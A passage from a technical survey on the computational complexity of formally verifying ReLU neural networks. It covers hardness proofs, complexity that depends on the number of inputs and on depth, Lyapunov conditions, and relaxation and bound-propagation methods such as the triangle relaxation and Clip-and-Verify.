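The published version of this proof requires only that the outputs of the repaired gadgets add up to zero, and places no limits on the inputs. Inputs of 0.5 and 1.5 then satisfy this requirement together, because their gadgets output −0.5 and 0.5, which cancel. Restricting the inputs to [0, 1] fixes this, since no gadget can then have a positive output.

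### Hardness for every input region

The one-hidden-layer queries built from 3SAT all use a box as the input set, but verification is also hard for other shapes, such as a ball. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024; version accepted at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The paper fixes a limit t and an input region for each number of inputs, so only the network varies. Deciding whether the network's output stays at or below t throughout the region is coNP-hard whenever the regions contain a ball, however small, whose centre an algorithm can find in polynomial time. Under mild conditions, the ball may have fewer dimensions than the input space.

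The proof starts from a problem about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with connections (edges) between some of them. Each edge has an integer weight, which may be negative. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of positive weight is NP-complete.

Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a network with one input per vertex and two hidden neurons per edge:

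f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ·(ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all edges and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j. If the inputs are 1 for the vertices in one group and 0 for those in the other, an edge contributes its weight when it crosses the cut and nothing otherwise. The output is then the weight of the cut.

Suppose a triangle has vertices A, B and C, with weight 3 on the edge AB and weight −2 on each of the edges BC and AC. Separating A from B and C cuts the edges AB and AC, so the cut has weight 3 − 2 = 1. The network also outputs 1 at the input (1, 0, 0).

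Other inputs correspond to mixtures of cuts. At (1, 0.4, 0), the output is 3·0.6 − 2·0.4 − 2·1 = −1. Each threshold between 0 and 1 defines a cut by separating the vertices with values above it from those with values below it. Thresholds between 0 and 0.4 separate C from A and B, a cut of weight −4. Thresholds between 0.4 and 1 separate A from B and C, a cut of weight 1. Multiplying each cut's weight by the length of its range and adding the results gives 0.4·(−4) + 0.6·1 = −1. Every output is a sum of cut weights with nonnegative coefficients, so the network can produce a positive output only if some cut has positive weight.

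The last step is to move this question into the chosen region. The network has no biases, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. For example, the triangle's network outputs 1 at (1, 0, 0) and 0.001 at (0.001, 0, 0). So if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive somewhere in every ball around the origin, however small. If the region contains a ball with centre p, the network f(x − p) + t therefore exceeds t somewhere in the region exactly when the graph has a cut of positive weight.

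The theorem also limits how well a fast algorithm can approximate the largest output. Suppose a polynomial-time method always returned an upper bound at most 1,000 times the true maximum. If f is a network built from a graph, its maximum on a region around the origin is at least 0, because f(0) = 0. The bound would be 0 if the maximum were 0 and positive otherwise, so we could use it to tell whether a positive cut exists. The same argument works for any constant factor. Froese and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a constant factor of the maximum unless P = NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, every fast bounding method therefore gives very loose bounds on some networks.

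### The same question about zonotopes

A network with one hidden layer and no biases also has a geometric interpretation. For vectors g₁, …, gₖ, consider the zonotope of all points λ₁g₁ + … + λₖgₖ where each λᵢ lies between 0 and 1. This is the earlier definition with a different centre and scale. To go as far as possible in a direction x, we set λᵢ = 1 if gᵢ·x is positive and λᵢ = 0 if it is negative. The largest value of x·y over all points y in the zonotope is therefore

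ReLU(g₁·x) + … + ReLU(gₖ·x),

which is the output of a hidden layer whose output weights are all 1.

For general output weights, we group the neurons by the sign of their output weight and multiply each neuron's input weights by the absolute value of its output weight. The neurons with positive output weights define a zonotope A, and those with negative output weights define a zonotope B. The network computes how far A reaches in direction x minus how far B reaches in that direction. A convex set lies inside another closed convex set exactly when it reaches no farther in any direction, so the network's output is never positive exactly when A lies inside B.

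In the controller, the first neuron defines A, the segment from 0 to 1, and the second defines B, the segment from −0.5 to 0. A does not lie inside B, which is consistent with the controller's output being positive for some inputs. For the two-input network ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(u) − ReLU(v), A is the diagonal of the unit square and B is the square itself. A lies inside B, so this network never outputs a positive number.

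Froese and colleagues prove the equivalence in both directions, so a fast test of whether one zonotope lies inside another would also work for these networks. They point out that Kulmburg and Althoff had already proved zonotope containment coNP-hard in 2021, which gives a second proof of the result. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) has since used the connection to settle how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs.

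Verifiers use zonotopes because they are easy to compute with, but checking whether one zonotope contains another is hard when the outer one is given by its generators. If the outer set is instead a polytope given by inequalities, the check takes one short sum per inequality. Converting the outer zonotope to this form can take exponentially long, because its number of faces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

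### What hardness means for a trained network

NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of queries. If P ≠ NP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm can answer every query correctly in time polynomial in the query's size. For a single network and property, the answer is a fixed yes or no, and a solver may still find it quickly.

NP-completeness also does not imply a particular network size at which verification becomes hard. A network with 300 neurons in one hidden layer can encode a 3SAT formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, but a modern SAT solver can solve a formula of that size in well under a second. The ACAS Xu networks also have 300 neurons each, and Reluplex finished checking the first property on most of them.

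The proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode a formula or a graph. Training chooses weights to fit data, and there is no obvious reason for them to encode a hard problem. But the theorems do not rule this out, and they provide no way to tell in advance which networks are easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange think it unlikely that anyone will find a practically useful class of networks and requirements for which reachability takes polynomial time. Froese and colleagues conclude only that such a class would need very specific assumptions about the network. One approach they mention is to build networks for which interval arithmetic gives good bounds. Such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but they may need exponentially many neurons.

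If P ≠ NP, no tool can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. A developer has to give up one of these, usually by letting the solver time out or answer "unknown". A timeout is not evidence that the property holds, because although a false property always has a short counterexample, finding one can be as hard as finding the only satisfying assignment of a large formula.

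## What makes a query cheaper or more expensive

The hardness proofs use networks that grow without limit, but a real query has a fixed number of inputs, neurons and layers. If some of these numbers are small, computing an exact answer may be feasible even in the worst case.

### Number of neurons

Sälzer and Lange note that reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, because a solver can then try every combination of phases by solving one linear program for each. The number of inputs needs no such limit, because extra inputs only make the linear programs larger.

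Neurons that keep one phase over the whole input set don't add to the count, and a solver can often identify them with little computation by bounding their weighted sums. For example, both of the controller's neurons have a fixed phase on the interval [0.1, 1], so one linear program per limit is enough. The table shows the worst case for the neurons that remain undetermined, assuming a computer solves a thousand linear programs per second.

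| Undetermined neurons | Linear programs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

Shrinking the input set can greatly reduce the computation a query needs, since fewer neurons change phase within a smaller set. The preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) states that the number of undetermined neurons governs how much computation complete solvers need in practice, and lists its precise effect on complexity as an open problem. The table gives only an upper limit, because many combinations of phases match no input.

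### Number of inputs

The number of combinations of neuron phases that match an input depends strongly on the number of input dimensions. In a network with one hidden layer and two input dimensions, each neuron changes phase along a straight line, where its weighted sum is zero. These lines cut the plane into the linear regions. The nth line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the earlier lines divide it into at most n sections, and each section cuts one existing region in two. A hundred neurons therefore produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions.

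With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, which are flat sets with one dimension fewer than the input space. Ferlez and Shoukry use the standard formula for the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can create,

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 100 neurons it gives:

| Inputs | Regions, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
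| 4 | 4,087,976 |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so the geometry no longer rules out any activation pattern. This happens, for example, in a digit classifier with 784 inputs and a hidden layer of a few hundred neurons.

The actual number of regions can be well below the limit if several hyperplanes meet at one point. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a tool for stability proofs, shows a network with two inputs and eight neurons that has 16 regions, rather than the limit of 37, because its eight lines all pass through a single point.

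To use these counts, an algorithm has to find the real regions without trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Ferlez and Shoukry rely on a known method that lists the regions of any set of hyperplanes in polynomial time when d is fixed. In each region, their algorithm then solves the usual linear program for each inequality of the safe set. With n neurons, m outputs and k inequalities, the running time is at most proportional to

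k · m · d² · nᵈ⁺² / d!

times the cost of one linear program. For a fixed number of inputs, this is polynomial in the number of neurons. If the number of neurons doubles, the formula grows 16-fold for two inputs and 4,096-fold for ten, and the linear programs also become larger.

### Two-level lattice networks

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, a ReLU architecture that they use for controllers. Such a network stores a list of affine functions and several groups of functions from that list. It computes the minimum of each group and outputs the largest of these minima. The controller can be written this way as N(x) = max(x, 0.5x), with each function in its own group.

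The order of the stored functions, from smallest to largest, determines which one the network outputs. The network is affine as long as this order stays the same, so the relevant hyperplanes are those where two stored functions are equal. The controller has only one, x = 0.5x, which is the point zero. A list of q functions gives q(q − 1)/2 hyperplanes. With one output and M groups, the running time is at most proportional to k · d · M · q²ᵈ⁺³ / d! times the time needed to solve a linear program.

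Ferlez and Shoukry tested their algorithm on random lattice networks with two inputs and one output. The networks had between 8 and 64 stored functions, with 20 networks of each size, and the program ran on 24 processor cores. With 64 functions there are 2,016 lines, which could create up to 2.03 million regions. The networks had slightly fewer regions, because any point where functions a and b are equal and b and c are equal also lies on the line a = c, so three lines meet there. The time to list the regions grew at almost the same rate as their number, as the theory predicts. The time to check a random limit on the output varied widely, because the program stops at the first violation. Two inputs are the easiest interesting case for this method, so these experiments are weak evidence about networks with six or ten.

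The polynomial bound also depends on the size of the lattice network. The number of affine functions in a deep ReLU network can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, and an equivalent lattice network has to store all of them. Converting a deep network into a lattice network can therefore make it exponentially larger, which cancels the advantage of the polynomial bound. Lattice networks are more attractive when they are trained from the start. They also save space when the same affine function applies in many separate regions, because they store it only once.

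### Depth

A second hidden layer of n neurons can cut every region of the first layer again, with up to n new hyperplanes. Froese and colleagues, in their work on parameterized hardness (ICLR 2026, extended September 2026), describe an algorithm that goes through the network layer by layer and lists the pieces into which each layer cuts the regions found so far. After the last layer, it solves the same linear programs as for a single layer. With L hidden layers of n neurons each, the running time is nᴸᵈ times a polynomial in the length of the query.

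An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One layer can create at most 2,369,936 regions, so six layers can create up to about 1.8 × 10³⁸. No computer could list that many regions, though the number is far below the 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of phases. Reluplex still finished on most of these networks, so a huge region count doesn't show that a query is infeasible, though a small one can show that it needs little computation.

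Regions of a later layer that lie in different regions of an earlier layer do not affect each other, so Yarbrough and colleagues divide the work among many processors. They report that their tool lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. With one hidden layer, the number of regions grows with the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, so a 150-fold speedup allows about 12 times as many neurons for two inputs, but only about 1.65 times as many for ten.

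Adding a single layer can change the complexity of verifying a property. Checking whether a network outputs zero for every input is possible in polynomial time if the network has one hidden layer, but is coNP-hard if it has two.

### Whether a faster method can exist

A running time of nᵈ is slow because the number of inputs, d, is the exponent of the network's size, n. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, it amounts to 10³⁰ steps, whereas a running time of 2ᵈ·n² would amount to about 10⁹. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·Nᶜ, where N is the length of the query, f can be any function, and c does not depend on d.

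Theorists use the W-hierarchy, a series of classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, to show that a problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Each class contains the one before it, and W[1] contains all fixed-parameter tractable problems. The classes are defined by the problem of deciding whether a logic circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k true values. W[t] allows at most t large gates (gates with more than two inputs) on any path through the circuit. Most researchers believe that every class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it. A standard W[1]-hard problem is to find k vertices that are all connected to each other in a graph with n vertices. Trying every group of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps.

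Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with L hidden layers can output a positive number is W[L]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, d. They also prove that, even for one hidden layer, the exponent of N in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the widely used assumption that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this assumption, region enumeration is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. The theorem would still allow an exponent of d/2, which for 100 neurons and ten inputs would reduce 10²⁰ steps to 10¹⁰.

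The proof for one hidden layer has to keep the number of inputs small, so it cannot use one input per logical variable as the 3SAT construction does. It starts from the problem of choosing one vertex of each colour in a graph with k vertex colours, so that the chosen vertices are all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, and each vertex gets its own whole number. Setting an input to a vertex's number selects that vertex.

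Three ReLU neurons can produce a narrow spike, which rises from 0 to 1 at a chosen value and falls back to 0. The network adds up two kinds of spikes:

- for each vertex, a spike where the input for its colour equals its number
- for each edge, a spike where the two inputs for its colours add up to the sum of its end points' numbers.

Suppose the red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the green vertex has 4 and the blue vertex has 8. The edges are 1–4, 2–8 and 4–8. The input (1, 4, 8) selects three vertices and matches two edges, so the output is 5. Adding the edge 1–8 would raise it to 6, the highest possible value for three colours. In general, the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required vertices exist, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that. No two pairs of numbers can have the same sum. If the red vertices were 1 and 2 and the green vertices 3 and 4, the edges 1–4 and 2–3 would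 both sum to 5, and the network could not distinguish them.

The proof is simpler for deeper networks. The first hidden layer computes which k variables of a logical formula the inputs select, and the later layers compute the formula's "or" and "and" operations in turn. Each additional layer can compute one more level of the formula, so the problem moves up the W-hierarchy as networks get deeper.

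Verification is NP-hard even with one input if depth is unlimited, because that input can store several choices as the digits of one number. For 352, the first hidden layer adds up nine steps, at 100, 200, …, 900, to find the digit 3. Subtracting 300 leaves 52, and the next layer extracts the 5. The number of layers grows with the number of digits. A one-input network with a fixed number of layers L has at most about nᴸ regions, so verification remains easy.

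### Narrow and repeated networks

The width of a network is the largest number of neurons in any of its hidden layers. Bournez and colleagues prove that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks of width 4 with four inputs. The problem takes polynomial time at width 1 and its complexity is open at width 2. For width 3, they cite a hardness result that relies on specially encoded inputs. The networks in their proof get deeper as the query grows. This is unavoidable because limiting both width and depth also limits the number of neurons, and reachability then takes polynomial time.

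They obtain this result from a study of networks whose output becomes their next input, as happens when a controller acts repeatedly on a system. The question is whether some starting point in one convex set leads to a point in another within T steps. Its complexity depends on how the query states T:

- If T is written as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is written in binary, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, but the proofs and the time to check them may be exponentially long.
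- If there is no time limit, it is undecidable, so no algorithm answers every such query correctly.

Because the number of steps is written in binary, it can be exponential in the length of the query. For example, 20 binary digits are enough to write a million. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

The proof uses the network as a computer. It stores the computer's memory, a string of bits, as a base-4 number between 0 and 1, writing each 0 bit as the digit 1 and each 1 bit as the digit 3. The bits 1, 0 become 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. A number whose first digit is 3 lies between 0.75 and 1, and one whose first digit is 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Because of the gap between these ranges, a continuous function can read the first bit. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit then moves the next digit to the front, as in 4·0.8125 − 3 =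 0.25.

A box of inputs also contains numbers such as 0.6, which starts with the digit 2 and is not a valid code. The network cannot convert these numbers to valid codes, because the valid codes are isolated points and a continuous function on a box cannot jump between them. Instead, its fourth output starts at zero, becomes positive when the network reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The target set contains only points where this output is zero.

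A query about a control loop is easier to verify when it covers few steps, because ten steps amount to ten copies of the network in a row, with up to ten times as many undetermined neurons. For a guarantee that holds for all time, it is better to check that every state in P leads back to P in one step. This check may fail even though the system never reaches an unsafe state, in which case a different P might work.

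The undecidable examples also magnify small differences, since each shift of the memory multiplies a coordinate by 4. Bournez and colleagues believe that the problem is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states, but have not proved it. The controller's closed loop never increases this distance, because its slope is 1 for negative states and 0.5 for positive ones.

### Smooth activations

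Many networks use smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid function instead of ReLU. Exact queries about these networks contain exponential functions, and whether any algorithm can always solve such queries depends on unproven hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version with a tolerance δ. The answer must be yes if some output lies within δ of the target set, and no if every output is more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in the remaining cases.

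They claim that this version is NP-complete at width 6 for nearly all common activations, including ReLU. The short proof of a yes answer is again an input. A checker computes the network's output on that input to within δ/4 and accepts if the result is at most 1.5δ from the target. To prove hardness, they replace each ReLU with a small group of smooth neurons that closely approximates it, which takes two extra neurons per layer.

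The hardness proof requires a fixed margin between the yes and no cases of the original ReLU queries, so that small imitation errors cannot change the answer. Bournez and colleagues state this margin in their main text but don't derive it there. The margin isn't obvious, because the output that detects invalid digits can exceed zero by an arbitrarily small amount. The 3SAT construction from the previous section has a fixed margin, but its networks have unlimited width.

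### Linear coupling and ball-shaped safe sets

With linear coupled constraints, the problem remains NP-complete, and the computation needed to enumerate regions barely changes. Comparing two runs of a network takes more computation because a solver may have to consider every pair of regions. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons can have 5,051 regions, which form up to 25.5 million pairs.

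A ball-shaped safe set is much harder to handle than a polytope, even if the network has no ReLUs at all. An affine map turns a box of inputs into a zonotope, and checking the safe set means finding the point of the zonotope farthest from the ball's centre. Consider the map

N(x) = (3x₁ − 2x₂ − 2x₃, 2x₂ − 2x₃),

with every input between 0 and 1. The farthest output is always the sum of some of the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the task is to choose which vectors to add. The longest single vector is (3, 0), with length 3, and adding either of the others to it gives a shorter sum. But (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) together give (−4, 0), with length 4. If the safe set is a disc of radius 3.5 around the origin, a solver that starts with the longest vector and adds others only when they help would miss the violation.

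Froese and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Shenmaier that this problem is NP-hard, and several 2026 papers showing that it is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of outputs. The number of outputs matters because a zonotope with n generators in m dimensions has at most about nᵐ⁻¹ corners, so with two or three outputs one can check them all.

The difficulty depends on the norm that defines the ball. In the ℓ∞ norm, the safe set for m outputs is a box with 2m inequalities, and each takes a short sum to check. In the ℓ1 norm, it has 2ᵐ inequalities, which is 1,024 for ten outputs and about a billion for 30. The running time is then exponential in m, but the problem is fixed-parameter tractable because the exponent on the network's size does not depend on m.

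Allowing a small error in the Euclidean distance has a similar effect. Shenmaier gave a randomised method that, with a probability of about 63 percent, finds a distance of at least 1 − ε times the maximum. Its running time is (1 + 2/ε)ᵐ times a polynomial. For ε = 0.1, the first factor is 441 for two outputs and about 1.7 × 10¹³ for ten. Froese and colleagues instead replace the zonotope with a similar one that has far fewer generators, and check all its corners. The number of generators needed depends only on m and ε, but the worst-case running time is longer than Shenmaier's.

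### Other convex constraints

For general convex constraints, the difficulty of a query depends on whether the user needs an exact solution. A counterexample may be irrational, as in the query from the previous section whose only solution is √2. For semidefinite constraints, a widely used family of convex constraints, whether exact solvability is in NP is a long-standing open problem, even without a network.

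With a tolerance δ, a list of phases works as a short proof again. Once the phases are fixed, the problem is convex, and standard methods can either find a point that violates each constraint by at most δ or show that no exact solution exists. They take polynomial time if the constraint functions are easy to evaluate and do not change too steeply. In the √2 example, the conditions are x² − 2 ≤ 0 and 2/x − x ≤ 0. The point x = 1.4142 satisfies the first and violates the second by about 0.00003, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 accepts it.

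As with relaxed strict inequalities, finding no point proves the property, but a point the solver finds may be a false alarm. For example, changing the first condition to x² − 2 ≤ −0.0001 leaves no exact solution, but the same solver would still accept x = 1.4142.

If the constraint is not convex, the search can be hard even within a single linear region. Murty and Kabadi proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function is non-negative somewhere in a polytope.

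### Lyapunov conditions

Yarbrough and colleagues study Lyapunov functions V that are ReLU networks, for continuous-time systems. They claim that it is coNP-complete to check either of the main conditions, that V is positive away from the target or that it decreases as the system moves.

The positivity claim is correct, but for its hardness they cite Murty and Kabadi, whose result concerns quadratic functions. The graph networks from the previous section give a more direct proof. Such a network f has one input per vertex and can output a positive number only if the graph has a cut of positive weight. For n vertices, define

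V(x) = (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)/(2n) − f(x).

If no cut has positive weight, f is never positive, so V is positive everywhere except at zero. If some cut has positive weight, that weight is at least 1. Setting the inputs to 1 on one side of the cut and 0 on the other then makes the first term at most 1/2 and V negative. In the earlier triangle example, V(1, 0, 0) = 1/6 − 1. Both terms scale with the input, so V also takes negative values in any box around zero, however small. When the corners of all linear regions are already known, the check is easy because V only has to be evaluated there.

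The decrease condition is computationally hard to check because of the system's dynamics. Within one region, V has a constant slope in each direction, so its rate of change is a weighted sum of the functions that describe the motion. Yarbrough and colleagues choose quadratic motions and equal weights, so this sum can be any quadratic function, and Murty and Kabadi's result applies.

The proof has gaps. It does not show that the constructed V is positive, or that the other regions contain no violations. It relies on the claim that a union of NP-complete problems is NP-complete, which is false in general. For example, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether its negation is satisfiable, but deciding whether at least one of them is satisfiable is trivial because the answer is always yes. The preprint also uses a violating point as the short proof without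 limiting its number of digits, the same omission as in the original Reluplex argument. For quadratic dynamics, a 1990 theorem by Vavasis that quadratic programming is in NP can repair this step. For arbitrary smooth dynamics, the claim of coNP-completeness remains doubtful.

If the system is linear and the controller is a ReLU network, an engineer can avoid this source of hardness by using a ReLU network as V. The change in V from one step to the next is then also a ReLU network, so the decrease condition becomes an ordinary query with linear constraints. A quadratic V would leave a quadratic problem in every region.

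### Complexity by setting

The table gives the complexity of finding a violation. Where finding one is NP-complete, proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Here n is the number of neurons per hidden layer, d is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers.

| Setting | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of ReLU neurons | polynomial time | Sälzer and Lange |
| One hidden layer, fixed number of inputs | polynomial time | Ferlez and Shoukry |
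| Two-level lattice network, fixed numbers of inputs and outputs | polynomial time | Ferlez and Shoukry |
| Fixed numbers of inputs and hidden layers | polynomial time, with nᴸᵈ as the main factor | Froese and colleagues |
| L hidden layers, growing number of inputs | W[L]-hard | Froese and colleagues |
| One input, unlimited depth | NP-hard | Froese and colleagues |
| Width 4, unlimited depth | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues, preprint |
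| Repeated network, time limit in binary | NEXP-complete | Bournez and colleagues, preprint |
| Repeated network, no time limit | undecidable | Bournez and colleagues, preprint |
| Smooth activations, width 6, with a tolerance | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues, preprint |
| Linear coupled constraints | NP-complete | follows from the proof by Sälzer and Lange |
| Affine map, box of inputs, Euclidean ball as safe set | NP-hard | Shenmaier, cited by Froese and colleagues |
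| Positivity of a ReLU Lyapunov function | NP-complete | Yarbrough and colleagues, preprint |
| Decrease of a ReLU Lyapunov function, nonlinear system | NP-complete (claimed, proof incomplete) | Yarbrough and colleagues, preprint |

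## Bounding the network with coupled constraints in place

Checking every combination of phases can require solving exponentially many linear programs, so a verifier first tries to answer the query without fixing any phases. It replaces each ReLU with a relaxation, keeps the coupled constraint unchanged, and checks whether a violation is still possible. If this looser problem has no solution, no input violates the requirement.

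### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. (If both have the same sign, the phase is already fixed.) The triangle relaxation replaces h = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0,

h ≥ z,

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities hold because ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z. The third comes from the straight line joining the endpoints of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line between these endpoints. The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set that contains this part of the graph.

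The triangle is exact at both ends of the range of z and least accurate at z = 0, where ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any output up to −ul/(u − l). This maximum error is 0.5 when z ranges from −1 to 1, but only about 0.09 when z ranges from −0.1 to 1, so better bounds on z make the relaxation much tighter.

The controller's two neurons have the weighted sums x and −x, both between −1 and 1. With a₁ and a₂ for their outputs, the relaxation is

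a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x, a₁ ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x,

a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ −x, a₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x.

The next state is 1.5x − a₁ + 0.5a₂, where x is the same x as in the inequalities. It is largest when a₁ is as small as possible and a₂ is as large as possible. For positive x, these values are a₁ = x and a₂ = 0.5 − 0.5x, so the next state is 0.25x + 0.25, which is at most 0.5. For negative x, a₁ is 0 and the next state is 1.25x + 0.25, which is below 0.25.

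The next state is smallest when a₁ is largest and a₂ is smallest. This minimum is 0.5x − 0.5 for negative x, which is at least −1, and x − 0.5 for positive x, which is at least −0.5. All next states therefore lie in [−1, 0.5]. Two linear programs prove the requirement without a case split, and the range they give is exact.

The result is exact because the extreme next states occur at x = −1 and x = 1, where the triangles have no error. Requirements that are tight in the middle of the range are harder to verify. For example, the controller satisfies N(x) ≥ 0.75x for every x, because N(x) − 0.75x = |x|/4. But at x = 0, the relaxation allows a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.5, which gives an output of −0.25. The solver returns this point as a possible violation. Running the network at x = 0 gives 0, so the point is not a real violation, but the query remains undecided.

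The proof for the next state depends on the shared x. Copying the input to the last layer, as described earlier, makes x available there, but plain intervals still do not record that all three neurons depend on it. They bound the copied term, 1.5·ReLU(x + 1) − 1.5, between −1.5 and 1.5, and −N(x) between −1 and 0.5, so the bound on the sum is again [−2.5, 2], as in the separate-set check.

### Bound propagation

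Computing each neuron's limits l and u precisely takes two linear programs, which is slow for a large network. Most fast verifiers instead use bound propagation, which finds one linear function of x that is never above the output and another that is never below it. Bound propagation encloses each undetermined ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is h = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

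The method works backwards from the output. The controller computes N(x) = a₁ − 0.5a₂. For a lower bound, we replace a₁ with its lower line and a₂ with its upper line, because a₂ has a negative weight. With α = 1, this gives

N(x) ≥ x − 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = 1.25x − 0.25.

For an upper bound, we do the opposite:

N(x) ≤ (0.5 + 0.5x) − 0.5(−x) = x + 0.5.

In a deeper network, each replacement leaves a linear function of one layer's weighted sums, which are affine in the previous layer's outputs. The method repeats the replacement until the function depends only on the input. This function can be minimised directly over a box by setting each coordinate to whichever limit makes its term smallest. The procedure is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors perform quickly.

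These bounds turn a linear coupled constraint into a constraint on x alone. Suppose the next state x' = 1.5x − N(x) exceeds its upper limit by at least δ, so x' ≥ 1 + δ. Since N(x) ≥ 1.25x − 0.25, x' is at most 0.25x + 0.25, so this requires x ≥ 3 + 4δ. Falling below the lower limit by at least δ, so that x' ≤ −1 − δ, requires x ≤ −1 − 2δ, because N(x) ≤ x + 0.5. Neither is possible on [−1, 1] for any positive δ, so x' stays in [−1, 1] as required.

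For a network N with one output, a violation is an input x in the input region where a·x + b·N(x) > d. We replace N(x) with its upper function when b is positive and its lower function when b is negative. Every violation satisfies the resulting inequality, so if no input in the region satisfies it, there are no violations. Some inputs that aren't violations may also satisfy it, so the check can raise false alarms.

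Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give much tighter bounds than others. The table shows three values for the controller's first neuron.

| Lower line | Lower bound on N(x) | Inputs where x' > 1 is not yet ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ ≥ x | 1.25x − 0.25 | none |
| a₁ ≥ 0.5x | 0.75x − 0.25 | none |
| a₁ ≥ 0 | 0.25x − 0.25 | 0.6 < x ≤ 1 |

### Shrinking the input box

Even the worst choice in the table confines any violation to inputs above 0.6. On [0.6, 1], both phases are fixed and N(x) = x, so the next state is 0.5x. A second pass over this smaller interval proves the upper limit.

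*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a verifier that splits the input box into smaller boxes whenever its bounds are inconclusive. Such a verifier normally computes a linear bound for each box, uses only its minimum, and then discards the bound. But the bound may already prove the property on part of the box, so *Clip-and-Verify* keeps it as a constraint that removes the proved part.

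Their example is a network with two inputs,

f(u, v) = ReLU(u − 7v + 6) − ReLU(5u − v − 7),

where u lies between −1 and 2 and v between −2 and 1. The goal is to prove f ≥ 0. The first weighted sum, z₁, ranges from −2 to 22, and the second, z₂, from −13 to 5. Bound propagation gives a lower bound of about −3.17, so it proves nothing. Zhou and colleagues then consider the case where the first neuron is inactive, which adds the constraint u − 7v + 6 ≤ 0.

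Relaxed clipping finds the smallest box that contains all inputs satisfying one such constraint. It bounds u by setting v = 1, the value that allows the largest u, which gives u ≤ 1. Similarly, setting u = −1 gives v ≥ 5/7. The new box has about 6 percent of the original area, and z₂ is at most −2.7 there, so the second neuron is inactive too. With n inputs, updating all the limits takes a number of steps proportional to n. The tool then recomputes every neuron's bounds on the smaller box from the linear functions it has stored, without another backward pass.

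Complete clipping skips the box and uses the constraint to bound each neuron directly. To find the largest z₂ when z₁ ≤ 0, it relies on a number β ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier. The product −βz₁ is never negative in this case, so

z₂ ≤ z₂ − βz₁.

The right side is linear in u and v, so its maximum over the original box is easy to compute. It is 5 for β = 0, about 1.86 for β = 1/7 and −3 for β = 5, and it increases again for larger β. Each value is a valid upper bound on z₂, whose true maximum is −3. The bound is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where the coefficient of u or v is zero, at β = 5 and β = 1/7. The algorithm sorts these breakpoints and picks the one where the bound stops falling, which takes time proportional to n log n. For several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which still gives a valid bound but may not give the best one.

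When both neurons are inactive, f = 0, so the property holds. It fails in the other case, since the neurons output 1 and 2 at u = 2 and v = 1, which gives f = −1.

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to the α,β-CROWN verifier and counted the boxes it had to examine. In the table, relaxed clipping runs after each cut and gives each half its own smaller box. The last column combines relaxed and complete clipping.

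| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
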